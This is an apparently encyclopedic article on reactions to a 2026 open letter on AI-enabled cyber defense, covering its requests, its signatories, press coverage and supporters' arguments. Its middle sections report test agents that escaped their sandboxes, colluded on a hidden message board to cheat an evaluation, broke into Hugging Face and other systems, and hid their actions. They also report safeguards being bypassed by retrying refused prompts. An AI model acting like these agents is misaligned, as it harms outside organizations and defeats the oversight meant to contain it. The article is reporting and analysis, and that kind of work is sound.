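# Reception and criticism of the August 2026 open letter on AI and cyber defense

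## The letter and the incidents that preceded it

On August 27, 2026, OpenAI published an open letter on its website titled "A call for collective action on cyber defense". More than 100 organizations signed it at launch, including OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Google. The signatories warned that AI-enabled cyberattacks, in which people use AI to find weaknesses, write attack code or run parts of the operation, would soon become far more common. They asked companies and governments to repair long-neglected weaknesses before the attacks came.

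In July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI published its full report on the break-in the day before the letter came out.

### The text of the letter

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is well under a thousand words long and opens with the sentence "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." It predicts that attacks will be "far more widespread and sophisticated" within months because AI models everywhere are becoming more capable. It gives hospitals, water treatment plants and the infrastructure of the internet as examples of what is at risk. The security blog flyingpenguin, which is hostile to the letter, correctly points out that it contains no incident data and cites no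 forecast. The letter also does not explain why the signatories expect the change within months.

The letter uses the term "defenders' window" without defining it. One explanation appears in *The Defender's Window*, a post that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI began releasing its models' cyber capabilities only to defenders it trusted. Other companies have since released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the best. On this account, the window is roughly that gap, the months in which defenders can use AI to find and fix old flaws before attackers everywhere have tools of similar strength.

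The letter sets out three principles. The first is that existing security practice will not be enough, because years of unpatched software, weak logins, excessive permissions and ageing systems have left organizations exposed, and security teams in critical infrastructure have long been short of money and staff. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) notes that attackers already exploit these weaknesses without AI. The second is that more defenders should have AI that is good at security work, since it makes specialist skills cheaper and a fix verified by one organization can protect many others. The third is that the response has to be collective and global. The signatories add that the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", because "no single company should control the future", which sits oddly with the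 alarm of the opening, since the same spread is what closes the window.

Most of the text consists of requests, which the signatories sort by who should carry them out.

The signatories ask the leaders of every organization to treat cyber defense as an immediate priority, with the urgency of an incident that outranks everything except critical business operations. They want organizations to fix their most dangerous weaknesses, check that the fixes work, and set a higher standard for the software they buy, build and deploy, including code written by AI. To limit costs, they suggest using cheaper models for broad coverage and keeping frontier models, the most capable ones, for the hardest problems. Where a patch would interrupt an essential service, they recommend "compensating controls", which are other protections around the unpatched system. This matters most for operational technology (OT),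 the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and production lines, because operators often cannot stop the equipment to install an update. Much of the later argument about the letter is about remediation, which means fixing a known weakness with a patch, a changed setting or a replacement, and then confirming that the fix holds.

The signatories want cybersecurity companies and technology partners to continuously test defenses against the strongest AI capabilities, and to provide AI tools that operators of critical infrastructure can deploy in practice, with people on hand to help. They also want vendors to work with equipment manufacturers on patches and interim guidance, and to share threat intelligence and tested playbooks. The letter mentions measurement only in this part, where the signatories say progress should show in how many organizations are protected, how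 fast they contain attacks and whether fixes work, but set no targets for these.

The signatories ask governments to coordinate defense at local, national and international level, to "impose costs on attackers", and to fund cyber defense, starting with essential services that lack the staff or money to protect themselves. In reporting this appeal, Crellin (2026) noted in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* that the Trump administration cut the staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency by about a third last year.

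The signatories also want governments to expand trusted access programs faster and to get defensive AI, authorized testing and hands-on support to hospitals, water utilities and local governments. A trusted access program gives vetted security workers models or features that a company withholds from the public. Signatories run the best-known ones, Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes two tiers: Blue, for common defensive work with the company's ordinary models, and Red, which gives approved organizations specialized cyber models for more sensitive tasks. By early September, about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak.

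The last group the signatories address is the frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models. The signatories say these companies should provide "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support, above all to defenders of critical infrastructure with few resources. The companies should also build tools that let operators monitor AI systems, and make sure that someone can trace an agent's actions and answer for them. The signatories ask them to invest in authorized testing and in private disclosure, which means telling a software maker about a flaw before making it public, and to share credible threat assessments with governments, security partners and open-source maintainers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed, so the leading developers are addressing themselves here, but this part of the letter includes no deadline, sum or named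 pledge.

Press accounts of this passage differ from the published text on one point. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), the letter called on frontier companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major cyber incidents, and SiliconANGLE likewise listed "support during live incidents" among the requests. The published letter has no such request. Its nearest phrase is about sharing tools and threat assessments to strengthen "preparedness, response, and recovery". The evidence does not show that OpenAI removed a promise. The letter's wording on OpenAI's website was the same on August 29 as on August 27, except for an added invitation for other organizations to apply to join. Reporters may have worked from an advance copy or paraphrased loosely.

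### The signatories

The list of signatories is broad for an open letter. It includes the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and most of the large security vendors, among them CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Okta. Visa, Mastercard, Citigroup and Capital One represent finance. Insurers, consultancies, chipmakers such as AMD and Arm, the telecom companies Deutsche Telekom and Lumen, and one carmaker, General Motors, also signed. Axios mentions think tanks as well, but a flyingpenguin writer who checked each name could verify only one nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security. Of the frontier AI companies, Meta, xAI and Mistral were missing from that early list.

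The reported number of signatories rose over several days. International Business Times' *Big Tech Is Again Sounding the Alarm on AI* (2026) counted 116 on August 28. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* reported nearly 130, and Techzine's *More than 130 tech companies warn of a surge in AI attacks* reported slightly more. The number had passed 150 by September 2, according to TechInformed, and OpenAI gave the same figure a day later. The new signatories joined through the application form. OpenAI approves each organization and lists it by name, without a logo. Most of the detailed analysis of the signatories uses the first 116 names, so its percentages describe the letter's first days.

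Those early signatories were mostly American. Flyingpenguin could verify 108 of the 116 and placed 87 of them in the United States, six in the United Kingdom, six in the European Union and four in Israel. It placed none in China, India, South Korea, Taiwan, Africa or Latin America. This is a narrow base for a letter calling for a global response, although many of the American companies sell worldwide.

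The signatories did not include the kinds of organizations the letter is meant to protect, an absence that critics later emphasized. By flyingpenguin's tally, none of the 116 names was a hospital, water utility or government. In IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026), Wolfgang Goerlich, a security practitioner on the research firm's faculty, also noted that no hospital or water utility had signed. The fuller list of 128 names that OpenAI later published had none of the three either.

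The blog's further claim that no operator of the internet's backbone signed goes too far, however, because the same post lists Deutsche Telekom and Lumen under "infrastructure that powers the internet". OpenAI has described the signatories as coming from critical infrastructure among other sectors, which is defensible if telecom companies and banks count, but misleading to a reader who thinks of water utilities. Among the signatories, the Center for Internet Security comes closest to representing public services. It runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides threat intelligence and incident support to thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, schools and public hospitals.

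### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a company whose platform AI developers use to store and share models and code, signed the letter about six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

The break-in grew out of an internal OpenAI evaluation that used a set of test problems, called ExploitGym, to measure how well the company's models could carry out cyberattacks. TechInformed reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the evaluation. The agents were supposed to stay inside closed test environments, but some got out and attacked outside services while looking for solutions to the test problems. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the live systems that serve its users, between July 11 and July 13, without any person telling them to do so.

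Hugging Face first detected the intrusion through a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then used more AI agents to analyze the attacker's log, which held more than 17,000 recorded events. The later figure is about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, but it includes only those Hugging Face could recover, so the true total may be higher. Most of the actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported from the company's account, so the count is better evidence of persistence than of skill. Hugging Face was worried about how quickly an agent could replace a failed path with a new one, and how much evidence this left for defenders to read.

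The number of agents involved became public only in late August. OpenAI had let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their main finding was that the agents had cooperated. Roughly 1,200 agents, each in a separate environment, had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, calls the attack an offshoot of the cheating. These totals cover only July 7 to July 13, the period OpenAI defined as the incident, and exclude any earlier activity on the board.

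According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), on June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Two weeks later, the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI next detected suspicious activity in its own systems on July 19, six days after the compromise ended. It informed Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21.

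According to the August 26 report, the agents had also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, which OpenAI did not name. They had broken into OpenAI's own systems too, and in some cases tried to conceal what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). Other agents had cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI (2026) had stated that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face, and that the unreleased model involved was an internal research prototype, which it had since deactivated and encrypted.

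Nearly all of this information comes from the companies involved. METR did carry out an outside check, but it was small. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three investigators spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI could redact their text, but they state that, except where marked, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

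### Other incidents, and their bearing on the letter

The breach led Anthropic to look for similar behavior by its own models. Crellin reports that on July 30 the company disclosed three incidents in which a Claude model had left its test environment and breached an outside organization's systems, a different organization each time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately reported 19 actions in which a model went beyond what its test permitted. By the end of August, the two companies listed first among the letter's signatories had each admitted that their models had broken into outside systems.

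The letter mentions none of this, though it does ask frontier companies to keep agents "traceable and accountable". The omission matters for how a reader should weigh the warning, because the letter's prediction is about people who use AI to attack, and nobody in the test incidents intended to attack an outside company. The agents that reached Hugging Face were also running with weakened safeguards on the computers of a company with enormous resources. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what current models can do to a real company's defenses, but much weaker evidence of how many criminals or hostile states will soon do the same.

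Brockman makes the connection that the letter leaves out, arguing that the incident gave "a peek into how the capabilities of a typical threat actor will evolve" over the following months. In his view, it also showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. He infers how models will likely be used from what they can do, and this inference depends on the claim that freely available models are only months behind.

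OpenAI was not alone in expecting rapid change, and the expectation predated the breach. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a rare joint statement that new AI models were transforming both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years," the agencies wrote, "it is months."

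## How the press reported the letter

Most of the coverage repeated the signatories' warning with little comment. But by the evening of August 27, reporters had already raised two of the main objections: that the signatories had committed themselves to nothing, and that some of them stood to gain from the alarm. News organizations also disagreed about the letter's subject. Some reported it as a warning about attackers with better tools, others as a sign that AI companies doubted their control over their own models.

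### The first day

Axios published the earliest report, at 1 p.m. Eastern time. Sabin (2026), in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*, wrote that organizations "now only have months to prepare", under a picture of a clock showing almost midnight. The letter is slightly less definite, because the signatories expect attacks to grow "in the coming months" and call the window limited but don't say when it closes. The article went online 18 seconds after the hour, so Sabin had probably seen the letter in advance and held the story until an agreed time. That would help explain why Axios described a request that is not in the published letter, for access to the most capable models during major incidents.

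Most of Sabin's Axios article summarizes the letter's requests. Sabin added that hackers had recently attacked US water systems with a script apparently written by AI. She also noted that the signatories had set no deadlines and pledged no money. SiliconANGLE repeated this caveat that evening, and WIRED did so soon afterwards. Both credited Axios, so the caveat comes from a single source.

The next report came at 3:58 p.m. from MoneyWatch, the business desk of CBS News. *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* opened by saying that leading AI developers were warning that "their technology may soon be used" for sophisticated attacks. CBS was more cautious in its forecast than the letter, which said that attacks "will" spread. It was also blunter about the source of the danger, since the letter blamed "models around the world" without mentioning the signatories' own. CBS attributed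 the letter to the "leaders" of the companies, although organizations signed it and no executive's name appears.

Open criticism began at 5:06 p.m. with Anna Washenko's Engadget article *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, which had the subheading "Duh." Washenko thought the warning was years late and read like an advertisement. But Washenko called some of the recommendations sound, singling out the request that frontier AI companies make their agents traceable and accountable.

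SiliconANGLE, in a report updated at 7:27 p.m., asked outside security practitioners for their views. Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, read the letter as an admission that most organizations fix old weaknesses too slowly to keep up as AI lowers the cost of an attack. John Gallagher, a vice president at Viakoo, accepted the letter's technical premise but did not share its optimism about defense. Both had a commercial interest in the subject, since Noma sells security products for AI agents and Viakoo sells them for industrial and connected devices. Kelley also said that the agents a company deploys are now part of its attack surface, the set of points where an intruder could get in. Her point was closer to the trouble the AI companies had been having than anything in the letter's opening paragraphs.

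### Reports that brought in the companies' own breaches

Neither Axios nor SiliconANGLE mentioned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. Coker (2026), in *Window to Tackle Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Narrowing*, also left it out. That report, which Infosecurity Magazine published on the morning of August 28, summarized the letter for security professionals without outside comment. TheWrap's *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action* quoted the letter at length and added a wave of attacks on water facilities, but did not mention the AI companies' own agents. All four reports presented the letter much as the signatories wrote it, as a warning about threats from other people.

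Other outlets mentioned the breaches near the top of their reports. The German broadcaster DW put them in its summary line, where Crellin wrote that concerns had emerged after models "escaped test environments and breached multiple organizations". The next morning, an unsigned report in the Turkish newspaper Hürriyet Daily News, *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats*, made the same connection and described Hugging Face in almost the same words. DW credits the news agencies AFP and Reuters, and the Turkish report has a San Francisco dateline, so the two probably drew on the same agency copy. The connection appeared widely, but it probably came from fewer newsrooms than the number of articles suggests.

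The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reported that the breaches had raised fears of agents "running amok" and had led some technology and government leaders to renew calls for curbs on AI. It also reported that OpenAI had admitted, a day before the letter, that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks* mentioned the break-in directly under its headline and noted that the victim had also signed the letter. Fox Business also described a case in which people directed the attack. According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated the company's coding tool, Claude Code, in 2025 to try to hack about 30 targets. That case fits the letter's prediction much better than the Hugging Face break-in, but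 few other reports mentioned it.

WIRED joked about the connection between the letter and incidents with rogue agents. Its weekly security roundup, which the Montana business site MATR excerpted in *The Cybersecurity Apocalypse Is Coming in ‘Months,’ AI Giants Warn* (2026), placed the letter after "a seemingly endless parade" of such incidents. It said the companies were now telling "everyone else" that they had mere months to prepare, and ended with "Good luck!"

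TechCrunch went furthest by writing in its headline that the companies wanted action "To Defend Against Rogue AI", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026), which reposted part of the article. The letter does not use the word "rogue", and the passages Slashdot quoted are about AI-related threats in general. TechCrunch argued more carefully that several signatories are in a "conflicted position" because they are still developing ever more advanced models while offering others for defense.

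The headline affected how people argued. One Slashdot reader replied that the companies "could just not run that AI". This is a reasonable reply to a warning about the companies' own agents, but a much weaker one to the signatories' warning, because they expect the danger to come from increasingly capable models everywhere, including models they do not run.

### Paraphrases that changed the letter

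Several reports made the letter's claims stronger. Coker put the phrase "narrowing window" in quotation marks, but the signatories wrote "limited window", which does not imply that time is already running out. Axios reported the signatories as writing that AI makes sophisticated cyber capabilities cheaper and more accessible to attackers, and TheWrap attributed much the same warning to them. The published letter has no such sentence. The signatories wrote that AI makes security work cheaper for defenders, and about attackers only that attacks will become more widespread and sophisticated. Cheaper attacks are a natural explanation for that prediction, and perhaps the one the signatories had in mind, but reporters added this explanation themselves.

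Other changes made the letter seem to ask more of AI companies than it did. The New York Times reported that AI developers should give hospitals and infrastructure providers "their best AI models". The letter asks for "responsible model access", which leaves each company to decide what is responsible and which models to include. Someone who read only the Times article might reasonably have expected a hospital to receive the strongest model available.

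Fox Business made a more consequential error. The signatories ask frontier AI companies to build monitoring tools and ensure that agents are traceable. Fox Business wrote that "operators" should build tools to track how AI agents are being used, directly after a sentence about operators of critical infrastructure. This shifts the job from the companies that make the agents to the utilities and hospitals that might use them. The request is also one of the few in the letter about controlling AI systems.

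Reporters also differed on whose letter it was. Fox Business and TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* attributed the requests to OpenAI throughout, as if the other companies had merely endorsed them. OpenAI published the letter and approved the list of names, but every signatory put its name to the same requests, including those addressed to itself.

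TechRadar reasoned that OpenAI and others had made little progress in asking for AI development to slow down, and that the letter was "the next best thing". If nobody can slow the technology, it argued, organizations had better prepare for it. This is a sensible way to relate the letter to the industry's other appeals, but the letter contains nothing about slowing down.

Trade coverage continued into September in a calmer tone. TechInformed's headline, *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*, presents the letter as a request for access to tools and mentions neither catastrophe nor a deadline. In CPO Magazine, a trade publication on privacy and security, John Strand, owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, approved of the call to share more information about attacks but wanted the companies to "go much further".

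### Whether the letter showed fear of losing control

The most influential interpretation came from The New York Times. Many readers saw it in The Irish Times, which reprinted the article with credit on August 28, so later references to an Irish Times analysis are actually to the New York Times article. The New York Times wrote that the letter "signaled" growing fear among major companies about how well AI can hack and whether its developers "can fully control the behavior of their models". The reprint does not mention that The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright in 2023. The lawsuit is a reason to check the interpretation against the letter, but hardly enough to dismiss it.

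The Community Voice, a Kansas newspaper, separated two fears in its report on the Hugging Face break-in: criminals can use AI to launch faster and more sophisticated attacks, and autonomous agents may do things that no person intended or authorized. Better access controls could help against both, but the other remedies differ. Police and sanctions can deter a criminal but not an agent that has escaped from a test, and a developer can shut down its own agent but not a stranger's copy of a freely available model.

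The first fear is plainly in the letter, but the second is hard to find. The word "control" occurs three times in OpenAI's published text, twice for ordinary security measures and once in the remark that no single company should control the future. It never refers to a model's behavior. The signatories ask governments to "impose costs on attackers", which only makes sense if the attackers are people or states. They do not mention Hugging Face's experience or Anthropic's three breaches, or ask any AI company to keep its agents inside a test environment or to stop a test that goes wrong. The New York Times reported that OpenAI had said it was tightening its own security to prevent such escapes, but the signatories request nothing like that.

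One passage gives the interpretation some support. The signatories ask frontier AI companies for "observability" tools, which show people what a system is doing, for shared practices in continuous monitoring, and for "agentic identities" that are traceable and accountable. An agentic identity is, roughly, the account or credential under which an agent acts. If it is traceable, an investigator who finds strange activity can work out which agent was responsible and who was running it. Companies have obvious reasons to want this after agents attacked outside services over the summer, but they would also want it if they worried only about criminals hijacking a customer's agents. These measures also mainly help people notice and attribute what an agent does, and people may not intervene when they notice a problem. In June, OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the company's monitoring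 raised an alarm.

The signatories never define "AI-enabled cyber attacks". Read broadly, the phrase could include an attack that an agent carries out with nobody directing it, but the letter gives readers very little reason to infer that the signatories feared this kind of attack.

The stronger evidence for The New York Times' interpretation therefore comes from outside the letter. The letter appeared one day after OpenAI's full report on the break-in. The New York Times noted that Meta had also said its models had done something similar, and that some AI developers had recently asked governments to regulate them so that the technology would not outstrip their ability to control it. A month earlier, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's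 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also expressed support for pacing AI's progress.

Concern about control predated that summer's incidents. Council on Foreign Relations' *Artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control*, an essay published before the letter, noted that the companies themselves had reported models that deceived people and attempted "to go rogue". In mid-September, KYMA's *Tech companies sound alarm on AI* (2026), an NBC News report, described a new push by industry leaders to slow the race. That push came too late to explain what the signatories meant in August, but it fits the view that some of them were worried about more than criminals.

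These statements still fall short of what The New York Times wrote. "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but it did not say that AI was already out of control. Individuals signed it, most of them employees of a few AI companies. Banks, insurers and chipmakers were among those that signed the cyber defense letter, and nobody has shown that Visa or General Motors did so because they were worried about how OpenAI's models behave. It is fair to infer that some people at the frontier AI companies feared losing control of their models when the letter came out. But the claim that the letter signaled this fear on behalf of "major companies" in general rests on the news of that summer, which the letter avoids.

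Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, made a related criticism that does not depend on guessing what the signatories felt. It argued that the AI companies had failed at the precautions they were now recommending, and that the letter requires no independent oversight. The first point is well supported for OpenAI, which acted late on its own agents' break-in, and for Anthropic, which looked for similar breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure. It does not apply to the many signatories that do not develop AI models, and a company can give good advice that it has failed to follow.

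Decrypt is right about what the letter says on oversight. The closest the letter comes to oversight is asking AI companies to share "credible threat assessments" with governments and others, and those would be the companies' own assessments. An open letter can't require anything, but this one could have asked for outside inspection, just as it asks governments for money. JB Branch, director of federal AI governance at the consumer group Public Citizen, criticized the same gap in *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*, arguing that a threat serious enough to demand urgent government action was serious enough for "binding rules, independent oversight, and accountability".

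## Why supporters think the warning was right

Many security practitioners agreed with the warning, including some who distrusted the companies behind it. They argue that computer systems are already full of weaknesses, and that AI reduces the skill and time an attacker needs to exploit them. They expect models that can do this to be available to anyone soon, so no company can protect everyone by holding its own model back, and defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. They add that defenders have an advantage, because a fix written once protects everyone who installs it.

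Most of the people who made this case in public work for security companies. SpecterOps, Sophos and Prophet Security each explained why they had signed. Two other advocates, Diana Kelley of Noma Security and Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, work for companies that were not on OpenAI's August 27 list but sell in the same market. Because all these advocates have an interest in the outcome, there is reason to look for outside evidence. A good deal exists for parts of the argument, mostly from government testers.

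### Old weaknesses and cheaper attacks

Few people dispute that the weaknesses already exist. In *Why SpecterOps Signed OpenAI’s Call for Collective Cyber Defense*, Frank (2026) explains why even small ones matter. SpecterOps sells software that maps "attack paths", the chains of accounts and permissions that an intruder can follow through a company's network. For example, a help-desk account might be able to reset the password of an engineer who can log in to a backup server that holds an administrator's credentials. Each permission looks harmless alone, but together they let an intruder who controls the help-desk account take over the whole network. Frank expects AI agents to make this worse, since each one adds more accounts and permissions.

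Critics of the letter accept this part too. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, told CPO Magazine that public money should go to basics, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet, before it goes to AI.

In a statement collected in *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI's Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense* (Alger, 2026), Kelley argued that AI can cause serious trouble without inventing any new technique if agents find flaws people missed and combine known methods at machine speed. Sreekanti (2026), in *Collective Cyber Defense*, argued that organizations could live with a backlog of known weaknesses when exploiting them took attackers weeks of manual work. Industrial systems had a similar protection because hackers needed a long time to understand them, but experts told Axios that AI was drastically shortening that preparation.

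These are informed judgments, but none of the speakers offered measurements with them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model can get through an attack on its own. The attack on one of these networks, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it.

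By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models had broken into a better-secured network in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two models had no human help and found routes that the designers had not planted.

This is strong evidence that AI can replace many hours of expert work, but weaker evidence about what an amateur can do today, because AISI switched off the OpenAI models' cyber safeguards for the test. The Last Ones also starts with the attacker inside a network that nobody is defending.

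### The spread of capable models

How much those safeguards protect anyone depends on how soon similar models appear without them. A month before the letter, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this delay at four to seven months. Two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well as the best closed models released that much earlier. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months.

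The open models' safeguards barely slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. Price was not much of an obstacle either. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek, which did not get as far. AISI, which does not sell security products, described the gap as time for defenders to prepare, much as Brockman had.

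Another test that July made the gap look wider. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers measured how far Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could turn a set of known flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent, against 76.2 percent for the leading US models. The US models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. Although Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, a reader in August could reasonably have doubted that open models would soon catch up on the hardest work.

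Within months, an open-weight model had caught up with the closed models of early summer on at least some cyber tasks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released in November, matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind closed models on a different scale, used by the research group Epoch AI.

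The letter gives no reason for expecting a change "in the coming months", but these figures provide one. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in capability from two closed models in April. With a delay of four to seven months, comparable open models would arrive between August and November. The forecast has held up well on capability, but that doesn't show whether attackers have used it.

Nahum told Alger that keeping offensive capability away from attackers is "unlikely to be a durable strategy" once comparable models are widely available, so defenders should assume that attackers have extremely capable AI and design their systems accordingly. Nahum therefore saw no reason in the letter to slow AI down and took "almost the opposite view". Chris Hughes, a colleague of Kelley's who was suspicious of the signatories' motives, agreed that capable models would spread and expected open-source models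 to bring AI hacking within reach of nearly everyone.

The test results support Nahum's view of withholding models, at least as a permanent defense. They offer much less support for the case against slowing down. Defenders have time to prepare only because the strongest models reach the public late or with safeguards.

Withholding may have widened the gap for a while. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that, if so, Kimi K3 may have been weak at hacking because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, leaving little to copy. This explanation is conjecture, and it depends on the accusation being true. But if followers do learn from the leaders' models, slowing the leaders would also slow the followers, and Nahum does not explain why the extra months would be useless to defenders.

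### Giving defenders the same tools

Security leaders had already argued for wider access in June, when the Trump administration blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models over a weakness in Fable's cyber guardrails. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 of them, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, had asked the government to reverse the decision. Joe Levy, chief executive of Sophos, was among them.

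They wrote that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders". The dispute was over the models' ability to write a proof of concept, which demonstrates that a flaw can be exploited. Attackers can build on a proof of concept, but security teams also use it to work out how to protect their systems. According to the group, several other models, including a Chinese one, could also write one.

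Stamos qualified this point, telling Axios that only Anthropic's Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. The argument that a restriction achieves nothing because rivals offer the same ability therefore applied to Fable, but much less to the most dangerous models.

Hugging Face is the best-documented case of a defender that needed an open model. During the July break-in, its security team first turned to a leading US model, but the guardrails hindered the work because the model could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines to analyze the attacker's traces, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. "Defenders need the same capabilities," said its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders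 Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* concluded from the case that defenders need open models at the frontier.

The incident supports a narrower claim, that Hugging Face needed a model that would not refuse but did not need the strongest one. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was months behind the frontier on AISI's tests.

Supporters also disagree about what form access should take. Delangue wants open models that anyone can use without permission. The signatories favor trusted access programs, in line with OpenAI's April action plan, which listed "Democratizing cyber defense" as its first aim but also called for tighter security around the most powerful cyber capabilities. Vetting keeps a model from some criminals, but a company that has not yet been approved may end up in Hugging Face's position during an attack. Open release avoids that delay but also gives attackers access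 to the model.

Frank, whose company is a partner in OpenAI's Daybreak program, accepts the need for authorization and safeguards but uses history to argue for openness. Some of SpecterOps' future staff came from the community around PowerView, a public tool that showed how an intruder could find privileged users and move through a network running Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts. Defenders could reproduce the techniques and learn to detect them. The work later led to BloodHound, which displays whole attack paths. Frank knows this history firsthand but doesn't estimate how many attacks the tools prevented or how many they made easier.

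John Peterson of Sophos, which takes part in both Daybreak and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, was more concerned with smaller organizations. Peterson argued that a powerful model has limited defensive value if only a few highly specialized organizations can deploy it safely and act on what it finds. The problem is real, although Sophos sells a product meant to solve it. Peterson also praised the letter for asking organizations to keep people responsible for consequential decisions. The published text contains no such request, so Sophos, like Axios, may have worked from an earlier draft.

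### One fix for many users

Kelley pointed out that attackers have shared tools and intelligence for decades and said defenders need to cooperate just as well. Kelley wanted automated systems that pass one defender's findings to others in time for them to act. The signatories' argument includes sharing "verified fixes". Sharing these helps most, because when the maintainers of a widely used program repair a flaw, they remove it for every user who installs the update.

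PHP is a programming language that powers most of the web, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026). It provided an example two months after the letter, when researchers who had audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws (The Next Web, 2026). *php2shell* (Deniz, 2026) explains how they work. In one, a request runs out of memory at the wrong moment, and PHP later uses data that it had only half prepared. In the other, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing at memory from an earlier request, which the next request then uses. Either flaw could let someone without an account run code on the server.

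The flaws, which AI had helped to find, were in PHP itself, so even a website whose own code was secure was exposed. Few site owners could have fixed PHP themselves. On October 21 the PHP team released four corrected versions, one for each branch of the language it still supported, according to The Hacker News' *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws* (2026). The sharing argument is strongest in cases like this, where a small group makes a fix available to a large part of the web.

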